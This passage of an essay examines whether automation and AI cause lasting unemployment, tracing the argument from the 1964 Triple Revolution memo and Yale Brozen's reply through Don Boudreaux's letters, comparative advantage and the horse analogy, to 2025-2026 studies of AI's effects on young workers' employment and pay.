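| 1969 | 3.5% | 77.9 million | 60.1% |
| 1974 | 5.6% | 86.8 million | 61.3% |

The forecast soon proved wrong. Unemployment fell every year from 1964 to 1969 except 1967, when it held steady, and the number of people with jobs rose by 8.6 million over the period. Private employers outside farming added more than nine million jobs, partly because people were leaving farms and self-employment. The committee had also written that Black unemployment could not be expected to drop substantially, but the official rate for nonwhite workers, most of whom were Black, fell from 9.6 percent in 1964 to 6.4 percent in 1969.

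The committee was right to worry about some groups. It observed that Black workers were regularly unemployed at more than twice the white rate. That was still true in 2000, when the rates were 7.6 and 3.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rates for selected demographic groups, annual averages, 1948-2000*. The committee also warned that people were leaving the labor force for good. Overall participation recovered, but only because more women took jobs. Men's participation fell from 81.0 percent in 1964 to 79.8 percent in 1969. Longer schooling and earlier retirement explain part of that decline, but the long rise in the share of prime-age men without paid work also began in the mid-1960s.

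Unemployment rose again after 1969 and reached 5.9 percent in 1971, higher than when the committee wrote. Beck points out that the later peaks, including one above 10 percent in 1982, came during or just after recessions. Productivity also grew much more slowly in the two decades after 1973 than in the 1960s, yet unemployment was higher. That doesn't fit the committee's explanation, because if fast-improving machines had been the main cause of joblessness, unemployment should have been higher in the 1960s.

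The record on pay is more mixed. Brookings' *For the Last Time, Robots Do Not Cause Unemployment* reports that the median working-age man earned about a third more in 2007 than in 1964, but most of the gain came in the 1960s.

### The tax cut and the Vietnam War

Johnson had signed a large income tax cut in February 1964, a month before the committee wrote to him. The cut left households and companies with more to spend, which the expansionists had predicted would reduce unemployment. Unemployment averaged 4.5 percent in 1965, before most of the military buildup in Vietnam, so the war cannot explain the first part of the decline.

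The growth of the armed forces during the Vietnam War explains part of the fall in unemployment. The armed forces added about 800,000 people between 1964 and 1968, and civilian unemployment statistics do not count soldiers. If all 800,000 had been civilians looking for work in 1969, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.5 percent instead of 3.5, still lower than in 1964. That calculation leaves out the jobs the war created at factories supplying the military, so the peacetime rate could have been higher.

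Hiring during the Vietnam War counts against the structuralists. If machines had made millions of people unemployable, extra spending of any kind would have raised prices without putting them to work, but employers hired them. The committee's defenders could reasonably object that it never predicted what would happen during a war. It had written that military and space spending, at a tenth of national output, was already holding unemployment down, and it expected that spending to be cut. But employment also kept growing after American troops left Vietnam in 1973.

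The 1960s support Boudreaux's conclusion more strongly than his explanation. In his July 2017 letter, he argued that prices and entrepreneurs would lead to new uses for workers. But in the 1960s the government was adding to total spending while workers moved to new jobs, so the boom doesn't show what prices alone would have done. The period fits the Economic Policy Institute's condition, that the country maintain demand, at least as well.

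The economy also may not have had much cybernation to absorb. According to The American Interest, industrial robots first appeared at about this time. The committee mistook a new technology for a mature one. Full employment in 1969 therefore shows little about how workers would fare once machines could do what the committee described.

### Yale Brozen's reply

Yale Brozen, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave a free-market answer in a lecture at Wabash College in Indiana on May 12, 1965. Chicago Booth's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* reprints an edited excerpt. Brozen does not name the memo in the excerpt, but he attributes to "doom-criers" the phrase "a permanently depressed class", which matches the memo's wording.

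Brozen began with a failed prediction from 1949, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener said automation would bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair." Since then civilian employment had grown from 59 million to 71 million, and factory workers' hourly pay had risen by more than 40 percent after inflation. Brozen also cited a Labor Department study of 17 offices that installed computers. Their total employment rose by an average of 7 percent over four years, though it fell in four of the offices.

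Much of this resembles Boudreaux's argument, including the list of old inventions, but Brozen chose his examples more carefully. He accepted that automation differs from other machinery because it senses conditions and adjusts itself, but he named earlier devices that did the same, such as the pressure cooker of 1680, windmill regulators and the governors on steam engines. A governor is closer to a computer than a bucket is, since it takes over a small decision from a person. It is unclear how much we can learn from it about a machine that can take over most decisions.

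Brozen blamed teenage unemployment on the minimum wage, which he said had risen from 29 percent of average factory pay in 1949 to 51 percent in 1963. That rise depends mostly on his choice of starting year. Congress raised the minimum from 40 to 75 cents in January 1950, and the new rate was already 54 percent of the 1949 factory wage that Brozen gives. Overall unemployment then fell to about 3 percent. He could have made a better case by starting in 1961, when Congress extended the minimum wage to many retail workers.

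His boldest claim was that technological change had created 20 million jobs in a decade. He calculated that if wages had risen only as much as they could have without new technology, employers would have offered 91 million jobs instead of 71 million. But by his own figures, only about 75 million people were working or looking for work. Employers would have been 16 million workers short, and competition for workers would have pushed wages back up. His calculation therefore measures how much automation raised the demand for labor, not how many people it put to work.

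Brozen and the committee also disagreed about how the poor had fared. The committee noted that the poorest fifth of Americans received 4.9 percent of total income in 1944 and 4.7 percent in 1963. Brozen answered that this group's average family income had risen by 28 percent after inflation from 1949 to 1962. These figures can both be right, because the group's share stayed about the same while total income grew.

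### The national commission

Johnson signed a law in August 1964 creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. By the time it reported in February 1966, unemployment had dropped to 3.8 percent. The commission separated two questions that the committee had conflated. It said that technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, and where, while the total demand for goods and services mostly determined how many people were unemployed and for how long.

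Conversable Economist quotes the commission's best-known sentence: "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work." That sentence fits Boudreaux's view, but he probably would not have written the next one, which makes it a continuing duty of economic policy to raise purchasing power in step with productive capacity. The commission thought unemployment had stayed high after the Korean War because demand failed to keep up with rising productivity and a growing labor force. It cited the economy's response to five years of expansionary policy as evidence.

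The commission also did not think that displaced workers could be left to the market. It recommended that the government hire people who could not find other work, help stranded families move, and offer fourteen years of free public education. It also proposed a minimum family income. Although the commission had rejected the committee's forecast, it recommended a milder version of the committee's remedy.

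### Income without jobs

The committee wanted the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not they worked. This income would replace unemployment insurance and the rest of what the committee called a patchwork of welfare measures. The committee also proposed a transitional program of public works, housing, transit and teacher training, but warned that these were unlikely to produce full employment.

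Two signers, Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald, thought even the transitional program belonged to the old economy. In a footnote, they predicted that machines rather than people would fill new openings for conventional work. That possibility matters most for Boudreaux's argument. The boom of the 1960s showed that employers still needed people, but since nearly everyone still lived on wages, a relative's wages or a pension, it did not test how people would get an income if employers stopped needing them.

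Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, thought the question of technological unemployment was a distraction. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he replied to Heilbroner that machines had displaced workers from farming and manufacturing but not from the labor market as a whole. He expected the world's problems to remain problems of scarcity, even though he had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

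An editorial in Life (1964) took the question more seriously and gave a different answer from the committee's. It told of a London clerk who had won $630,000 in a soccer pool, quit his $29-a-week job and asked why he should work any more. Life suggested that if machines were going to take people's jobs, people should buy the machines and live on what they earned. A worker who had already lost his wages would struggle to do that, so he would have to buy his share beforehand or borrow the money.

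## From human-like robots to generative AI

Boudreaux's list of old tools does not reassure everyone who worries about thinking machines, because tools like the bucket cannot think. In 2017 he began to use another comparison, between robots and humans. A reader had told him that she feared robots because human-like ones were becoming more common. In his April 2017 letter, Boudreaux asked what could be more human-like than humans.

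### People as the most human-like robots

By his figures, the American workforce grew from 62 million people in 1950 to 160 million in 2017. If human-like newcomers push existing workers out of their jobs, unemployment should have soared. Instead it fell from 5.3 to 4.5 percent, and labor-force participation rose from 59.2 to 63.0 percent.

This is strong evidence against the lump-of-labor fallacy. If the number of jobs had stayed at its 1950 level, about 63 percent of the 2017 workforce would have had no work. The participation figures are weaker evidence for his argument. Comparing only the first and last years hides the fact that the rate rose until about 2000, because women were taking jobs, and then declined.

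Boudreaux conceded in the letter that robots and humans differ and that some of the differences "might indeed justify your anxiety", but he did not say which ones. He repeated the comparison without the concession in a postscript to his July 2017 letter, and again in May 2018, when a reader sent him an essay by the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking had written that AI would destroy middle-class jobs and leave only "the most caring, creative or supervisory roles". In *R.I*, Boudreaux answered that every newborn baby adds to the world's stock of real intelligence. He wrote that this stock grew by 280 percent during Hawking's 76 years, while jobs and average real wages also rose.

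The 280 percent figure is too high if it refers to growth in the number of people. World population was about 2.3 billion when Hawking was born in 1942 and about 7.6 billion when he died in 2018, an increase of roughly 230 percent. An increase of 280 percent would require a starting population of 2 billion, which the world had passed by about 1930. The error barely affects the argument, since the population more than tripled either way.

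In December 2019, Boudreaux told a student that each new worker is like a robot "brilliantly engineered" to have a human's dexterity and intelligence, and that he was not worried at all.

The economist David Henderson (2017) made the same case using the example of women's entry into paid work. He wrote that 18.4 million women and 43.8 million men had jobs in 1950, and that by 2015 the numbers were 78.0 million and 84.4 million. The 2015 figures cannot all be people with jobs, because they add up to more than the entire workforce that Boudreaux gives for 2017. But men's employment still grew a great deal. Henderson's readers pointed out that the population had also doubled, and that the share of men aged 25 to 54 in the labor force had dropped from 98 to 88 percent.

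### What new workers bring with them

Someone who joins the workforce spends their wages on food, housing and haircuts, and so adds to the demand for labor as well as the supply. A robot buys nothing for itself, and the money it saves goes to its owner or to customers. They will probably spend it, as Boudreaux's argument about released resources implies, but they may spend it on things that other robots make.

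The pace could also differ, because companies can copy software much faster than families can raise children. The American workforce grew by about 1.4 percent a year between 1950 and 2017, slowly enough for businesses to build offices and factories for the new workers. One of Henderson's readers asked what would have happened if 78 million women had arrived in six months instead of 65 years.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, explains the economics behind this. If labor grows while the stock of machines and buildings does not, each extra worker adds less and wages fall. Wages rose over the last two centuries mainly because technology and investment grew faster than the number of workers. Tabarrok expects the same with AI, since AI should speed up technological progress and is only a partial substitute for people. That is a reason for optimism, but it depends on whether investment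 grows faster than the supply of artificial workers. Boudreaux's population figures come from a period when the supply of workers grew slowly.

Human competitors also cannot work for long for less than it costs to live, which puts a floor under the wages of everyone who competes with them. A machine might cost much less than that to run, so we cannot infer from the growth of the human workforce what would happen to pay below that floor.

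### Heaven on earth or more jobs

By 2025 the worry had shifted from robots to generative AI, systems such as large language models that produce text, code, images and other work on request. Boudreaux also changed his argument and began to rely mainly on scarcity, which means that people want more than available resources can supply.

His clearest version is an August 2025 letter to the Wall Street Journal. Another correspondent had worried that AI would produce a flood of goods while leaving too few jobs for people to earn the money to buy them. Boudreaux, in *If ONLY An Earthly Heaven Were On the Horizon*, replied that there are two possibilities:

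1. AI ends scarcity. All prices fall to zero, and nobody needs an income.
2. AI does not end scarcity. People still have unmet desires, and entrepreneurs employ workers to meet them.

He thinks the first is impossible, and would be cause for rejoicing if it happened. Lasting unemployment appears in neither.

In October 2025, Boudreaux added a condition when he wrote in *Let’s Worry About Heaven On Earth When That Prospect Is Closer* that jobs will exist as long as people have wants and "entrepreneurs and workers are free to bargain with each other". He also made the stronger claim that unless AI becomes "godlike", people will have demands that only other humans can meet. In February 2026, he wrote that demand for human labor will last as long as there are wants that AI and other nonhuman processes "cannot fully satisfy".

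The argument about the first possibility is sound, since unemployment would be harmless if everything were free. The problem is with the second, which covers every world where some things aren't free, including one where AI is very cheap. AI might leave some wants unmet only because electricity or land is limited, but that doesn't mean a person could meet them, or could do it for less than a machine.

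### An android for a dollar an hour

An essay on the blog Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical android that does everything people do, including management, but better. It costs $10 to buy and $1 an hour to run.

Suppose a bakery pays its staff $15 an hour. It replaces them with androids that cost $1 an hour, and bread gets cheaper. Customers spend what they save on something they could not afford before, perhaps a tailored coat. As Boudreaux predicts, an unmet want has attracted an entrepreneur, in this case a tailor. But the tailor can also choose an android at $1 over a person at $15, and so can the owner of the next new business. A person can compete only by accepting about $1 an hour or less. Wants and jobs never run out in this example, but the jobs pay almost nothing.

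Boudreaux does not consider this case in his three letters on scarcity. His best answer would be that prices would fall along with wages. Once androids do the baking, a loaf costs little more than the flour, the energy and a few minutes of android time, so a dollar buys far more than it does now. If labor were the only cost of anything, a person earning $1 an hour could buy an hour of android work with an hour's pay and might live well.

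But food and housing also require land, so rents would not necessarily fall. They might rise if android owners wanted the same land for factories and power plants. Whether $1 an hour is a comfortable wage depends on how much of a worker's budget goes to things that androids cannot make more of.

The example also shows how much Boudreaux's prediction about joblessness depends on the words "free to bargain." Without a minimum wage, people in this world would have jobs, but with terrible pay. A minimum wage would leave them unemployed, and Boudreaux could blame the law. Neither outcome would refute his prediction, though workers would be poor in both.

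### Comparative advantage

Economists who share Boudreaux's optimism usually appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in the work that requires them to give up the least, even if someone else does everything better. Suppose a computer can write 100 reports or teach 2 lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The computer is better at both, but each lesson it teaches means 50 fewer reports, while each lesson the person teaches means only one fewer. As long as computers are in short supply, it makes sense to use them for reports and let people teach.

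The person is better off with the computer than without it, because a lesson can now trade for up to 50 reports. The principle explains why a very capable AI need not leave people with nothing useful to do. In April 2026 the economist Ryan Bourne correctly told Semafor that comparative advantage "doesn't disappear because AI gets better".

Comparative advantage does not set the wage, however. If anyone can rent another hour of computer time for $1, and that hour produces two lessons, no teacher can charge more than 50 cents for one. The principle still holds at that price. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues more generally that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle does not determine who gets the gains. Even Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* says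 only that it is possible for everyone to keep a good job, though readers took it as a promise.

The android and the lesson differ mainly in how easily someone can add another machine. If AI stays scarce enough that some work is never the best use of its time, people can earn good wages doing that work. But if AI becomes abundant and cheap, their wages have to compete with what it costs to run.

### The horses again

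Horses presumably had a comparative advantage in something too. Slate Star Codex quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on England, where the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Like DeLong, Clark explains that the horses could all have kept working only at a wage too low to pay for their feed.

The timing of the horse's decline is a problem for any argument from a long record. Horse numbers kept growing even after railways replaced horses for long-distance haulage and steam engines replaced them for driving machinery. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Albrecht (2026) in *You are not a horse*, but by 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained. Someone in 1900 looking back on sixty years of steam power would have seen no reason to expect the collapse.

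Tabarrok thinks people are in a better position than horses were. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that one engine replaced about the same number of horses in every task. An AI that can replace a thousand programmers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute for people, which leaves room to specialize. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology, such as tractors. And because people own the machines, the extra income goes to people, who may spend it on things that other people make.

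He acknowledges that although more AI raises the amount a person can produce, the price of the product may fall by more. He would worry about fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would take over many jobs without making society much richer.

According to Albrecht, demand for human labor would disappear only if no dollar anyone spent went to a human worker at any stage of production, from the coffee farmer to the barista. If AI took over 85 percent of the economy and people did 30 percent of the work in the rest, labor would still receive at least 4.5 percent of all income (0.15 × 0.30).

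This is a good answer to predictions that human work will vanish, but people would be in trouble long before it did. American employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of gross domestic income. If that share fell to 4.5 percent, the economy would have to be about eleven times as large for total pay to stay the same. Albrecht accepts that 4.5 percent is "not utopia", and he stresses that labor's share can fall while total pay rises.

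### Work that people want from people

Boudreaux claimed in October that only other humans can meet some demands, and this claim has better support than he gave it. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), an essay by the economist Alex Imas, uses Starbucks as an example. Coffee is easy to mechanize, and the company tried to run its shops with more automation and fewer staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store, because customers stayed longer when baristas were hospitable and wrote notes on their cups by hand.

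Albrecht cites experiments in which people would pay 44 percent more for a human-made artwork when others could not have it, but only 21 percent more for an AI-made one. He also notes that as countries grow richer, their people spend more of their income on services, which tend to require more human labor than goods do.

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that this will last, and Albrecht relays his comparison with soft drinks. Original Coca-Cola once had half the soda market. Its share fell below a fifth as companies added Diet Coke, energy drinks and sparkling water, even though many people still liked the original. If AI keeps creating new products, the share of spending that goes to human-made goods could fall in the same way. Writing notes on cups by hand is a real job, but it is hard to know how many such jobs people will pay for.

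### Who owns the machines

If wages did fall far, a person's income would depend mostly on what they owned. According to Slashdot's summary, *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once AI can fully replace labor, wealth will concentrate among those who are richest at the time. They propose a global progressive tax on capital. The technology writer Ben Thompson finds the logic sound but expects people to keep preferring human company and human-made content.

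*Robots Are Us* (2017) models a worry close to the one Boudreaux dismissed in August 2025. Under certain conditions, smart machines take good jobs from the people who buy what the machines produce, so greater supply eventually reduces demand. Well-targeted redistribution between generations and skill groups can prevent this, but less targeted policies can make it worse. The result comes from the model's assumptions, not from observation, but it describes a third possibility besides paradise and plentiful jobs.

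Boudreaux's answer, that prices will fall to zero, protects people without property only if everything becomes free. Otherwise, they need wages, shares or a public payment such as the guaranteed income that the Triple Revolution committee wanted. In *On Bernie Sanders on AI*, his April 2026 reply to Senator Sanders, Boudreaux (2026) does not mention jobs, but he writes that Americans should decide the future of AI by voting with their own dollars in free markets. People who had lost their wages to AI would have few dollars to vote with.

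### How much AI can do now

These objections matter more as AI gets closer to the android, and it has come a long way in work done at a computer. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026), a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that about ten people with current AI could do most of what the council, which has a staff of about 35, did when he ran it. He thinks AI could do 95 percent of the job he had there as a junior economist in the 1990s. The rest was looking after his boss on trips, including finding a new tie after a spill. Furman also built a system that can write an economics paper from a short prompt in two to ten hours.

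He does not think AI could replace the chairman, who spends the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. In his account, a job's mix of tasks protects it, rather than the talent or seniority of the person doing it.

### Employment so far

For all its ability, generative AI has had little visible effect on total employment. Semafor reported in April 2026 that the US unemployment rate was 4.3 percent, lower than the rate Boudreaux cited for 1950. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant impact on the American labor market by July 2026. The five years in Amodei's prediction have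 not passed, but the figures so far are what Boudreaux would expect.

The most worrying findings concern young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. After controlling for changes that affected whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers saw no such decline.

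The gap has grown since. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts it at 19 percent in June 2026, up from 15 percent by the same measure a year earlier. Employment of young workers had dropped by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and had grown by about 10 percent in the others. Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

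Critics had other explanations, which Fortune (2026) lists as interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the pandemic. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and adjusted for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. It was also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

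Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, measured unemployment directly. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left school. Because unemployment in this group always jumps in summer, they compared June through August 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared the graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant rise in unemployment. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

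Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a sales manager widens the gap in the payroll data without becoming unemployed. That would be the kind of adjustment Boudreaux expects, though the graduate may earn less than planned.

The evidence on pay is less settled. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's AI to do. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in heavily exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was much larger for service workers and the lowest-paid. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the change so far has been mostly in employment, with little in base pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, their result counts against Boudreaux's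 optimism about living standards but not against his claim about unemployment.

### From adjustment to lasting unemployment

None of these studies covers even four years of generative AI, so they cannot show whether a change is permanent. Forecasts differ widely. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement in July calling for action on AI. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists. Eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

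Wang and Wong (2026), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, built a model that allows for lasting unemployment. In it, AI learns from workers, makes them more productive and replaces them if they and their employers cannot agree on new pay. With American data, the model implies that productivity triples while employment falls by 23 percent, with half of that drop in the first five years. It also has a second long-run outcome, in which AI improves without limit and employment rises. Wang and Wong emphasize how uncertain the effects are.

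The hiring gap could become more than an adjustment problem if it cuts off training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice and mentorship, while young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge. Furman learned his trade by doing the junior work that he now thinks AI could do. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money immediately, but it may take ten years to notice that it has nobody to promote.
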